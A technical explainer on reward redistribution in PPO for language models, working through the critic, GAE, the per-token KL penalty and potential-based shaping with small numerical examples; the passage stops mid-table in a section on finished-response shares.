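# Redistributed token rewards in PPO for language models: the critic, GAE and the per-token KL penalty

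## From one reward-model score to an update for every token

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that developers use, among other things, to fit a language model to human preferences. They first train a separate network, the reward model, to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. The language model then writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model gives each finished response a single score, and PPO updates the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score applies to the whole response, but the language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and PPO needs a number for every token before it can raise or lower that token's probability.

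In the usual set-up, another network, the critic, supplies most of the per-token information that the single score lacks. Reward redistribution adds a step to this set-up, splitting the score into one reward per token before PPO computes anything. Understanding what this split could do requires a fairly close look at what PPO does without it.

### What enters the reward

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduces an early OpenAI project that trained models to summarise Reddit posts. It makes a good example because its code and settings are public. The policy (the language model in training) starts as a copy of a model already fine-tuned on human-written summaries. Another copy stays frozen as the reference model, π_ref. The policy reads a prompt of at most 512 tokens and samples a summary of at most 53 tokens.

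The reward model is the same kind of network with one extra linear layer, which turns the network's internal state at any position into a number. It is trained on pairs of summaries, one of which a human labeller preferred, with the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ is the logistic function. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to the score of every response to that prompt changes nothing. It also uses the model's output at only one position, the end-of-sequence token that marks the end of a response, and the pipeline reads the score R only there. If the policy never emits that token, the response gets a fixed score of −1, because training never defined any other score for it. Even before it is split across tokens, the score is only a rough measure of human preference. The largest reward model in this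 run, with 6.9 billion parameters, agreed with the human choice on about 69% of validation pairs.

PPO would happily exploit the weak spots of such a score, so the reward also contains a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. At every token it adds

−β (log π(a_t | s_t) − log π_ref(a_t | s_t)),

where a_t is the token that the policy chose, s_t is the text up to that point and β sets the strength, 0.05 in this run. Averaged over the policy's own samples, the bracket is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another; hence the name per-token KL penalty. If the policy gives a token probability 0.5 where the reference model gave it 0.1, the penalty is 0.05 × log 5, or about 0.08, and it falls on that token.

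The reward r_t for every token but the last is therefore the KL term alone, and the last token gets R plus its own KL term. Huang and colleagues print one completion in which the reward at the end-of-sequence token is 4.50 and every other reward is a small penalty. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) observe in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the penalty holds no information about how to raise the score. It only restrains the policy, so everything the policy can learn about quality comes from R.

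### Return, advantage and the critic

Reinforcement learning describes behaviour as a sequence of states and actions. For text, the state s_t is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action a_t is the next token, which is appended to form the next state. The return is the sum of all rewards in a response. The reward-to-go at token t is the sum of rewards from that token onward, r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …, where a discount γ below 1 shrinks later rewards.

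For text, γ is usually 1, meaning no shrinkage. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), Schulman, Moritz and colleagues used γ below 1 for simulated walking robots to reduce noise from rewards far in the future, and accepted that this biases the update however good the critic is. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert explains that this trade makes little sense for text because the reward model judges the completion as a whole, and there is no principled reason why an early token should count for less of that judgement. With γ = 0.99 and a 500-token response, less than 1% of the score would reach the first token. Lambert allows that discounting may be used again for agents that take separate steps such as tool calls.

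Three quantities describe how good a position or a choice is:

- V^π(s_t), the value, is the reward-to-go that the policy π can expect on average from state s_t.
- Q^π(s_t, a_t) is the same expectation after the policy has committed to token a_t.
- A^π(s_t, a_t) = Q^π(s_t, a_t) − V^π(s_t), the advantage, is how much better that token is than the policy's average choice at that point.

PPO weights each token's update by its advantage. A positive advantage should make the token more likely and a negative one less likely, and Schulman and colleagues note that this choice of weight gives nearly the lowest possible variance in the update. V^π is unknown, so a network called the critic, V, estimates it. The critic is usually another language model of the same size, with a layer that outputs one number per position.

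The critic gives an immediate verdict on each token through its one-step prediction error,

δ_t = r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t).

The error compares the critic's forecast before the token with the reward received plus its forecast after the token. Appending a token to a text has only one possible outcome, so if the critic were exact, δ_t would equal the true advantage. Real critics are wrong, sometimes badly, which makes δ_t alone a biased estimate. Another estimate uses the actual rewards from that token onward and subtracts only the baseline V(s_t). It is unbiased however inaccurate the critic is, but it is noisy because it also depends on every token sampled afterwards.

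Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues analysed in that 2015 paper, blends the two:

Â_t = δ_t + (γλ) δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + … = Σ_l (γλ)^l δ_{t+l}.

At λ = 0, the advantage estimate is just the one-step error. At λ = 1, the critic's intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the reward-to-go minus V(s_t). Values of λ in between discount the later errors. Unlike a γ below 1, a λ below 1 introduces bias only to the extent that the critic is inaccurate. Huang and colleagues use γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, and Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default λ for language models.

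### A four-token response

In an invented example, a four-token response gets a score of R = 2.0, and the critic's forecasts before each token are 0.5, 0.8, 0.4 and 1.5. The forecast after the last token is 0 because no reward remains. The example omits the KL penalty to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward r_t | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
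| Critic's forecast V(s_t) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| One-step error δ_t | 0.3 | −0.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Advantage Â_t at λ = 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Advantage Â_t at λ = 0.95 | 1.34 | 1.10 | 1.58 | 0.50 |

GAE computes advantages backward from the last token. At λ = 0.95, the advantage of token 4 is its own error, 0.5. Token 3 gets 1.1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 1.575, token 2 gets −0.4 + 0.95 × 1.575, and so on to the first token.

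Only token 4 has a reward, but all four tokens have advantages, and these differ. At λ = 1 each advantage is 2.0 − V(s_t), so the differences come entirely from the critic's baseline. The critic's value falls from 0.8 to 0.4 once token 2 is in place, so that token's one-step error is negative, and at λ = 0 PPO would lower its probability. At λ = 0.95 or 1, its advantage also includes the reward at token 4, and PPO raises its probability. Which update is right depends on whether token 2 really lowered the expected reward.

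PPO then feeds the advantages into two losses. For the policy, let ρ_t be the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled the response. PPO maximises the average over tokens of

min( ρ_t Â_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_t ).

With ε = 0.2, PPO raises the probability of a token with a positive advantage until it is 20% more likely than when the policy sampled it, and lowers the probability of a token with a negative advantage until it is 20% less likely. Past those points the token's gradient is zero. Huang and colleagues make four passes over each batch of 512 responses before they sample new ones. They also standardise the advantages first, as is common practice, by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The update therefore depends on a token's advantage relative to the other tokens in the batch. If the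 batch consisted of only the response above, the mean at λ = 0.95 would be about 1.13, and PPO would lower the probability of token 4 even though its advantage is positive.

The critic's loss is the squared difference between V(s_t) and a target, which is Â_t plus the critic's earlier forecast. At λ = 1 the target equals the reward-to-go, which is 2.0 for each of the four tokens. At λ = 0.95 the targets are 1.84, 1.90, 1.98 and 2.0, because the critic's earlier forecasts lower them slightly. With a terminal reward, the critic is therefore trained toward nearly the same target at every position of a given response. It learns to tell positions apart only from many responses that begin similarly and end with different scores.

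### The case for denser rewards

The problem is worse for responses longer than the four-token example. The last error reaches the first token with a weight of λ raised to the distance between them. At λ = 0.95, that weight is 0.95³, or 0.86, in the example, about 0.07 for a 53-token summary, and below one in a hundred billion for a 500-token response. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives 500 tokens as typical of the first systems trained on human preferences, and 10,000 to 30,000 tokens or more for hard competition mathematics. At those lengths, an early token gets almost no credit directly from the score. Nearly all its credit comes through what the critic has learned about nearby states.

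Rewards this sparse have long been a problem in reinforcement learning. Chan and colleagues point to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game notorious for its infrequent rewards, and to earlier language-model work in which finer-grained feedback produced better models. That work needed people to label pieces of responses, which is expensive. Much of the appeal of redistribution is that it requires no new labels and no new training of the reward model.

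Li, Li and colleagues (2024) illustrate this complaint in *RED*. Asked whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse, a model answers "Yes, Walter Elias Disney was indeed…", and the reward model scores the answer 0.8. They argue that "Yes" matters most because it determines everything after it, but its reward under the terminal scheme is zero.

The example supports a claim about rewards better than one about PPO, because PPO updates each token using its advantage rather than its reward. If the critic's forecast jumps after "Yes", that token immediately gets a large positive temporal-difference error. Huang and colleagues describe the trained critic as close to a per-token reward model, so in principle PPO already has a dense signal. The practical case for redistribution therefore depends on critics being poor or slow to learn, and Zhang reports that their quality for language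 models is still debated. Some newer algorithms drop the critic. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), for example, compares several responses to the same prompt and, in its standard form, gives every token of a response the same advantage.

### Two ways to split the score

Methods of redistribution differ in what a token's reward may depend on. In a prefix-based method it depends only on the text up to and including that token. Li and colleagues run the ordinary reward model over the response and read its output at every position instead of just the last. Write Φ_t for the output after token t, and Φ_0 for the output on the prompt alone. The reward for a token is the change that it causes:

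r̃_t = Φ_t − Φ_{t−1}.

Summing the token rewards over the response cancels the intermediate scores and leaves R − Φ_0. Li and colleagues say in places that the token rewards add up to the original score, but their derivation includes the extra −Φ_0. This term does little harm because it is the same for every response to a given prompt.

Huang and colleagues print outputs from their one-billion-parameter reward model. The redistributed rewards are the differences between consecutive outputs. In a summary that ends "leave me alone?", the model gives −4.63 at "leave", −3.93 at "me", −1.83 at "alone", 0.24 at the question mark and 0.65 at the end-of-sequence token. Redistribution would give "me" a reward of 0.70, "alone" 2.10, the question mark 2.07 and the end-of-sequence token 0.41. Near the start of the same summary, the output falls from −4.99 to −7.04 at the word "for", which would get a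 reward of −2.05. The rewards can be positive or negative, and can be larger than the score itself. In this example, much of the positive reward still goes to the last few tokens.

Huang and colleagues regard the reward model's outputs before the end-of-sequence token as invalid, because its training loss never applied to those positions. They found these outputs almost always negative, across all their policies and reward models. A prefix score may still carry information, because the network has learned to judge summaries, but nothing in the training forces it to predict the final score. They also initialise the critic from the reward model, so at the first step of training the critic's predictions are these same prefix scores.

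In a whole-response method, by contrast, a token's reward depends on the finished text. The general form is a share of the score,

r̃_t = α_t · R, with the shares α_t adding up to 1.

Chan and colleagues divide R among the tokens using attention, the weights with which a transformer combines information from different positions. They take the weights from the reward model's last layer at the moment it produces R, average them over the layer's parallel attention heads, and rescale them so that the weights on the response tokens sum to 1. Their method, Attention Based Credit, adds almost no computation, since the reward model computes these weights anyway. The simplest method of this kind gives every token an equal share, R divided by the length of the response. In both methods every token's share has the same sign as R, whereas score differences can reward some tokens and penalize others in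 the same response. In the first version of their formula, Chan and colleagues add the shares to the terminal reward, which doubles the total. They then switch to a weighted mix, w times the shares plus (1 − w) times the terminal reward, so that the total is R again. Li and colleagues adopt the same mix.

Other researchers assign credit for the outcome using Shapley values from game theory, averages over many sampled continuations, or counterfactual comparisons. Zhang's survey catalogues these methods.

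Applied to the four-token response, with invented prefix scores of 0.1 for the prompt and then 0.9, 0.3, 1.4 and 2.0, and invented attention shares of 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the schemes give:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Score differences | 0.8 | −0.6 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Attention shares | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
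| Reward-to-go, terminal | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | |
| Reward-to-go, differences | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 0.6 | |
| Reward-to-go, shares | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | |

Apart from the prompt's 0.1, the response earns the same total reward in every scheme. Chan and colleagues and Li and colleagues both argue on theoretical grounds that redistribution leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But redistribution can still change training, because a run takes a limited number of noisy steps from a particular starting model, and the advantage determines the direction of each step. From the second token on, the reward-to-go differs between the schemes, and so do the critic's targets. The KL penalty is also combined with a different reward at each token.

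## Derivation: token rewards computed from the text so far

In the four-token example, score differences gave each token a different reward-to-go than the terminal scheme did. By a few lines of algebra, most of that difference cancels before PPO updates the policy. This kind of redistribution can help or hurt only where the cancellation fails.

The state s_t is the text before the policy picks token t. The reward model's output on that state is Φ_{t−1}, which we write as Φ(s_t) to make the formulas easier to read. Φ(s_1) is the score of the bare prompt. Each token's reward is r̃_t = Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t), except that the last token, T, gets R − Φ(s_T). The KL penalty adds the same amount to both schemes, so we leave it out of the algebra.

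### The reward-to-go loses a term that the token cannot affect

With γ = 1, the redistributed rewards from token t to the end add up to

(Φ_t − Φ_{t−1}) + (Φ_{t+1} − Φ_t) + … + (R − Φ_{T−1}) = R − Φ_{t−1} = R − Φ(s_t).

Under the terminal scheme the same sum is R. Redistribution therefore subtracts Φ(s_t), a number that the earlier text had settled before the policy chose token t. The policy gradient multiplies each token's weight by ∇ log π(a_t | s_t). Averaged over the tokens that the policy might have chosen, the subtracted part contributes

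Σ_a π(a | s_t) Φ(s_t) ∇ log π(a | s_t) = Φ(s_t) ∇ Σ_a π(a | s_t) = Φ(s_t) ∇ 1 = 0,

because the probabilities add up to 1 however the weights of the network change.

Suppose the policy has two possible next tokens, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The gradient of the sampled token's log-probability with respect to the likelier token's logit (the raw number from which the network computes its probability) is 0.2 when the policy samples the likelier token and −0.8 when it samples the other. Subtracting Φ(s_t) = 0.5 changes the update by −0.1 in 80% of samples and by +0.4 in the other 20%. These changes average to zero, so the expected update stays the same.

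A quantity with this property is called a baseline, and the critic's forecast V(s_t) is also one. Schulman and colleagues prove more generally that subtracting any function of the states and actions before a_t leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

The rule applies because Φ(s_t) depends only on earlier text. Each token reward also uses the score of the previous state, but in text that state is just the current one with its last token removed. The reward therefore depends only on the current state, although Li and colleagues describe their token rewards as non-Markovian, meaning that they depend on more than the current state.

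### A shifted critic cancels the rest

The baseline argument covers only λ = 1, and it holds only on average. If the critic has adjusted to the new rewards, a stronger result holds for each individual response and every λ.

The critic predicts the reward-to-go, which has fallen by Φ(s). If the critic's forecast under the terminal reward is V(s), the matching forecast under redistribution is V(s) − Φ(s). The one-step error for any token but the last is then

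δ̃_t = [Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] + [V(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_{t+1})] − [V(s_t) − Φ(s_t)] = V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t) = δ_t.

At the last token, where no forecast follows, the TD error is [R − Φ(s_T)] − [V(s_T) − Φ(s_T)] = R − V(s_T), which is also unchanged. GAE computes the advantage only from these errors, so the advantage is unchanged too.

Take a three-token response with prefix scores of 0.2 for the prompt, then 0.5, −0.1 and 1.0.

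| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix score before the token, Φ(s_t) | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Terminal reward | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Critic V for the terminal reward | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| One-step error δ_t | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Redistributed reward r̃_t | 0.3 | −0.6 | 1.1 |
| Critic V − Φ for the redistributed reward | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| One-step error δ̃_t | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
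| Advantage at λ = 1, either scheme | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Advantage at λ = 0.95, either scheme | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

Token 2 has a redistributed reward of −0.6, but its advantage at λ = 0.95 is 0.27, exactly the same as under the terminal scheme, because the critic's forecasts offset the difference in rewards.

Li and colleagues prove a version of this identity in an appendix, using the exact value function V^π. They conclude that redistribution keeps the same optimal policy and allows faster convergence. The proof supports the first conclusion but counts against the second. If the critic is exact, both schemes produce the same advantage for every token of every sampled response, so PPO makes the same updates. Any speed-up therefore has to come from errors in the critic. The noise is also the same. At λ = 1, the advantage is R − V^π(s_t) in both schemes, and its randomness comes from the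 tokens the policy samples later, which Φ(s_t) cannot predict any better than V^π does.

### The end of the response and the prompt

The identity is a case of a result on reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to guide a learner. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that one can add the difference in any function of the state, called a potential, between successive states without changing which policies are optimal. They also showed that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless one assumes more about the task. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) restates that the guarantee holds whether or not the potential is correct.

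In tasks that end, the potential must be zero after the last step. Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that each step takes back the potential the previous step added, but no step follows the last one to take back what it added. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) writes the first and last states as s_0 and s_T, and shows that shaping changes an episode's return by γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). With γ below 1, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks as episodes get longer. Text generation always stops and usually has γ = 1, so the term stays at full size.

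The potential of a finished response is zero because its score R is already in the rewards. Redistribution adds shaping to the terminal reward, so the last token gets R + 0 − Φ(s_T), which is 1.0 + 0.1 = 1.1 in the example. If the potential after the last token were also R, token 3 would get 2.1 and the response would earn 2R − Φ(s_1), counting the score twice. Responses would still rank in the same order by score, but the KL penalty would have half its intended weight. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately keeps a non-zero potential at the end, giving up the guarantee of an identical optimal policy for a stronger effect on learning speed.

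Responses can end at different lengths without causing trouble. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) sets the potential to zero at whatever step an episode ends. Müller and Kudenko point out that this rule also covers episodes cut short by a step limit. In the summarisation pipeline of Huang and colleagues, a summary that reaches 53 tokens without an end-of-sequence token gets a fixed score of −1. Plain score differences for such a summary would add up to the reward model's output at the 53rd token, minus the prompt's score, and that output could easily be −5. The difference between that output and −1 varies from response to response, so it is not a baseline and would change what PPO optimises. The last token of a cut-off response therefore has to receive −1 − Φ(s_T).

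The theory and the appendix proof of Li and colleagues use the discounted difference γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t), but their reward formula and pseudocode omit γ. The two versions agree when γ = 1. Otherwise, omitting γ gives every token but the last an extra (1 − γ)Φ_t. With γ = 0.99 and a prefix score of −5, the extra term is −0.05 per token, close in size to the KL penalty of 0.08 in the earlier example. Since the prefix scores in that pipeline are almost always negative, this term would slightly penalize longer responses.

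Redistribution subtracts the prompt's score, Φ(x), from the total. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that shaping leaves every episode's return unchanged only if the initial state has zero potential. Φ(x) enters only the first token's reward, so no later token's advantage contains it.

Φ(x) lowers the first token's advantage by the same amount whichever token the policy sampled, so at λ = 1 it has no effect on average, and a trained critic learns this offset and cancels it anyway. Li and colleagues see a benefit in Φ(x), reading it as an optimistic starting value for prompts with positive scores, which encourages exploration, and as a pessimistic one for prompts with negative scores, which encourages caution. That idea comes from algorithms that choose actions by comparing estimated values, where an overestimate leads the learner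 to try new actions, but a PPO policy does not choose tokens that way.

### A critic that has learned nothing

The cancellation needs a critic that has shifted by −Φ. The opposite extreme is a critic stuck at zero, which adjusts to nothing. For the same three-token response it gives:

| Advantage with V = 0 | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal reward, λ = 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
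| Redistributed reward, λ = 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Terminal reward, λ = 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Redistributed reward, λ = 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 1.10 |

At λ = 1 the two schemes differ by exactly Φ(s_t), which is 0.2, 0.5 and −0.1. The expected gradient is the same, but now the noise differs. For a given state, the average squared weight on the gradient is

Var(R | s_t) + (V^π(s_t) − b)²,

where b is the baseline. That is 0 for the terminal reward and Φ(s_t) for the redistributed one. Ignoring how the weight and the gradient vary together, redistribution reduces noise at a position if the prefix score lies closer to the expected final score than zero does.

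Suppose the true expected scores before the three tokens are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.4. Zero differs from them by 0.6, 0.7 and 0.4, and the prefix scores differ from them by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5, so redistribution would make the updates for tokens 1 and 2 less noisy and the update for token 3 slightly noisier.

Below λ = 1, the expected gradient changes as well. With the same critic in both schemes, the redistributed advantage minus the terminal one is

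−Φ(s_t) + (1 − λ) [Φ(s_{t+1}) + λ Φ(s_{t+2}) + … + λ^{T−t−1} Φ(s_T)].

The bracket is not a baseline, because it contains the prefix scores of later states, which depend on the choice of token t. It has little effect in the three-token response, where it adds 0.05 × (0.5 − 0.095), or about 0.02, for token 1.

The bracket matters a great deal in a long response. With a critic at zero and λ = 0.95, an early token gets almost nothing from the terminal reward, but under redistribution its advantage is roughly a weighted average of the later prefix scores, mostly those of the next few dozen tokens, minus the score just before it. The token gets credit if the reward model's score for the text so far rises soon afterwards. The best theoretical case for redistribution is that it gives early tokens a signal before the critic can. It is the right signal only if a rise in the prefix score predicts a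 higher final score.

### Redistribution as a starting point for the critic

The shift identity also works in reverse. PPO with redistributed rewards and a critic V computes the same advantages as PPO with the terminal reward and a critic V + Φ. A critic that outputs zero with redistributed rewards therefore gives the same advantages as a critic equal to Φ with the terminal reward. In the example, a critic that forecasts 0.2, 0.5 and −0.1 has one-step errors of 0.3, −0.6 and 1.1 under the terminal reward, which equal the redistributed rewards.

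Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved the corresponding result for Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated reward-to-go, or Q-value, for every action in every state. After each step, the algorithm moves the entry towards the reward received plus the best estimate for the next state. Suppose one learner starts from a table Q₀ and receives shaping rewards, while another starts from Q₀ + Φ and receives none. If both see the same experience, every update changes both tables by the same amount, because the terms that the shaping reward adds for the first learner are already in the second learner's table. The tables therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state, so learners that choose by comparing action values behave identically. Wiewiora concludes that, for a task with discrete states, one should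 start the table at the potential instead of using shaping rewards.

Changing one entry in a table doesn't affect the others, so an initial advantage stays in its entry until experience replaces it. A neural critic shares its weights across all states, so training it on one text changes its predictions for others. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for the equivalence unrealistically strict.

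For PPO, a version of the equivalence also holds with neural networks. The critic trains toward Â_t plus its own earlier forecast. Suppose one critic, V_θ, trains on redistributed rewards, and a second, V_θ + Φ, trains on the terminal reward, where V_θ is the same network and Φ is the frozen reward model's score for the prefix. Both have the same advantages. The second critic's forecast and target are both higher by Φ(s_t), so the squared difference and its gradient for θ are the same, and the two runs stay identical throughout training. Redistribution by score differences thus amounts to adding a frozen reward model to the critic, which then needs to learn only the correction V^π − Φ.

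A critic that only starts as V₀ + Φ matches this at the first step and then drifts away, because training can overwrite the part that came from Φ. Redistribution may therefore have an advantage over a good initialisation, and Wiewiora suggested that shaping might still help a learner with a restricted representation of the state. Redistribution could also have a drawback, because if Φ jumps between tokens for reasons unrelated to the final score, the critic has to learn those jumps to cancel them.

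The equivalence also requires a fixed potential. Müller and Kudenko report that if the potential changes during training, the optimal policy is still preserved, but changing the starting values no longer reproduces the learning process. Reward models are normally frozen during PPO, so this condition usually holds.

Even a perfect potential helps a learner only if its starting values are suitable. Müller and Kudenko tested Q-learning on a 25-by-25 grid, where the learner had to walk from one corner to the opposite one, and used the optimal values as the potential. When all Q-values started at 1, or all at −1, the learner failed to converge in 100,000 steps. When they started at zero, it converged quickly but its performance took much longer to settle. Starting values within 0.01 of zero removed that delay. Q-learning explores differently from PPO, so these numbers do not transfer to PPO, but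 the dependence on the sum of potential and starting value does.

### Good and bad prefix scores

With an untrained critic, redistribution therefore helps if Φ predicts the final score and hurts if it does not. The outputs that Huang and colleagues print suggest that it may not. The summary that ends "leave me alone?" has a final score of 0.65, but its prefix score at the word "leave" is −4.63, which is off by 5.28. A forecast of zero would be off by only 0.65. With a zero critic and λ = 1, redistribution would raise the next token's weight from 0.65 to 5.28.

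Part of this error is harmless. If Φ were too low by the same amount at every position before the end, the differences between neighbouring scores would not change, and only the last token would receive a large extra reward. At λ = 1, standardising the advantages would also remove much of a shared offset. But in that summary the outputs rise over the last few tokens, so the offset is not constant. The rise may mostly reflect that the text is approaching a plausible ending. One summary is very little evidence, and other reward models may well have more reliable prefix scores.

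The matter gets worse if the critic starts as a copy of the reward model, as it does in Huang and colleagues' pipeline; other codebases make other choices. A copied critic already forecasts Φ, so under the terminal reward its first advantages at λ = 1 are R − Φ(s_t). Adding redistribution makes them R − 2Φ(s_t):

| First advantages | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic copied from the reward model, terminal reward, λ = 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
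| Critic copied from the reward model, redistributed reward, λ = 1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Critic copied from the reward model, terminal reward, λ = 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Critic copied from the reward model, redistributed reward, λ = 0.95 | 0.54 | −0.06 | 1.20 |

The terminal rows match the rows for a zero critic with redistributed rewards, as the equivalence requires. In the redistributed rows here, Φ counts twice. Token 2's advantage falls from 0.45 to slightly below zero. For the token after "leave" in the printed summary, the weight at λ = 1 would be 0.65 + 2 × 4.63, or 9.91.

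Double counting affects early training and fades as the critic learns the shifted target. It is easy to avoid by starting the critic's output at zero. With redistributed rewards, this critic gives the same first advantages as a critic copied from the reward model gives with the terminal reward. A pipeline that already copies its critic from the reward model therefore gains little from score differences at the start, because the critic already contains the same information.

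### GAE already redistributes the score

Schulman and colleagues interpreted GAE as reward shaping, with the critic as the potential. If Φ = V, the shaped reward is r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), which is the one-step error δ_t. Summing these shaped rewards with the discount γλ instead of γ gives the GAE formula.

PPO with a terminal reward thus already splits the score into token rewards. In the three-token example these are 0.1, −0.3 and 0.6, which add up to 0.4. This is R minus the critic's forecast for the prompt, just as score differences add up to R − Φ(x). Redistributing with the reward model and then applying GAE shapes the reward twice, with an effective potential of V + Φ.

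Their account of λ uses what they call the response function,

χ(l; s_t, a_t) = E[r_{t+l} | s_t, a_t] − E[r_{t+l} | s_t],

which measures how far choosing a_t changes the expected reward l steps later. Added up over all l, with the discount, it gives the advantage. For a terminal reward without the KL penalty, the whole effect of a token arrives at the end of the response, perhaps hundreds of steps later. Shaping with the exact value function moves all of it to l = 0, so that the token's own shaped reward contains its full effect and later rewards only add noise. A discount of γλ can then remove the later rewards without losing anything. With an approximate critic, shaping moves only part of the effect forward, and λ cuts off the part that still arrives more than about 1/(1 − γλ) steps later, which is 20 tokens at γ = 1 and λ = 0.95.

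On this reading, score differences can help when λ is below 1, because the bias from λ now depends on the errors of V + Φ instead of those of V alone. If the prefix scores capture an early token's effect that the critic still misses, the cut-off from λ adds less bias. If V is already accurate, a critic that has to learn V − Φ instead starts out less accurate and can't end up better. The shaping in GAE also has the advantage that the critic keeps learning how the current policy tends to continue a text, while a frozen reward model's prefix score contains no information about the policy.

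### Response-level scores and the unbiased gradient

He, Xia and colleagues (2025) use the same baseline argument in the other direction in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*. They suppose that every token has a true but unobservable reward, and ask whether a score for the whole response is enough to train on. Their theorem assumes that the response score is the discounted sum of the token rewards, and that each token's reward depends only on the token and the text before it.

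The proof starts from the policy gradient with the true rewards, in which token t's weight is its expected reward-to-go. It then adds the rewards of all earlier tokens to that weight. These rewards are already fixed when the policy picks token t, so they act as a baseline and the expected gradient stays the same. The sum of the earlier rewards and the expected later rewards is the expected score of the whole response, given the text up to and including token t, so the unknown token rewards drop out. One can estimate the expected score by sampling further continuations from that point or, with less computation, by using the score of the one response already sampled. He et al. conclude that PPO and critic-free methods such as GRPO can already model token-level rewards.

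At γ = 1, the theorem's assumption holds for any response score, because the reward can be zero until the last token and equal the whole score there. Rewards defined as score differences also satisfy it, apart from a constant that depends only on the prompt. The theorem therefore implies that every way of splitting the score into rewards computed from the text so far gives the same expected gradient, including a single terminal reward. This generalizes the telescoping argument.

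He and colleagues define "token-level modeling" as having an unbiased policy gradient, so their theorem proves less than the phrase suggests. A method that gives every token of a response the same weight meets this definition, but it learns which tokens matter only by averaging over a great many responses. Unbiasedness doesn't determine how many responses a method needs, and the whole argument for denser rewards is that they reduce this number. To address sample efficiency, He and colleagues derive a near-optimal baseline, which is again the expected final score given the text before the token, and argue from it that PPO should have smoother gradients than GRPO. The result relies on a simplification, made for convenience, about how the score and the gradient vary together.

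For PPO, the theorem also assumes an exact value function, whereas actual PPO uses a learned critic, λ of about 0.95 and a clipped objective. He et al. note that PPO needs a well-initialised critic, especially when the score is only right or wrong, as in mathematics. They also acknowledge that converting a response score into token rewards may improve training in practice, because implementations can fall short of the theory. Where a true token-level signal exists, such as from a detector that locates errors, they suggest that rewarding the token it applies to may help early in training, although in theory the signal could equally be added to the response score.

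When a method claims gains from token rewards, the improvement could come from the finer resolution or from extra information that entered along with it. For score differences, the algebra rules out the first explanation, so any gain must come from the reward model's scores of unfinished text. The theorem does not extend to attention shares, because a token's share depends on words the policy writes later. The shares of earlier tokens are therefore not yet fixed when the policy picks a token, and subtracting them can change the expected gradient.

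## Derivation: token rewards computed from the finished response

Equal shares and attention shares add up to R for every response, but GAE leaves out the rewards of earlier tokens when it computes a token's advantage. When the rewards are computed from the finished response, this omission biases the gradient, and a short calculation gives the size of the bias.

Let α_1, …, α_T be the shares, and let

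P_t = R (α_1 + … + α_{t−1})

be the total that the tokens before t receive. At γ = λ = 1 the reward-to-go from token t is R − P_t. Compared with the terminal reward, the expected gradient at state s_t changes by

−Σ_a π(a | s_t) E[P_t | s_t, a] ∇ log π(a | s_t).

For score differences, P_t equals Φ(s_t) − Φ(x), which is the same for every candidate token a, so the sum is zero. For shares of the finished response, P_t is not yet fixed when the policy picks token t, and the token can change it by changing the score or the shares.

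### Position weights at a fixed length

Suppose that every response has T tokens and each token gets R/T. The shares are then constant and only the score can vary. Token t has a reward-to-go of R(T − t + 1)/T where the terminal reward would give it R. With T = 4 and R = 1:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
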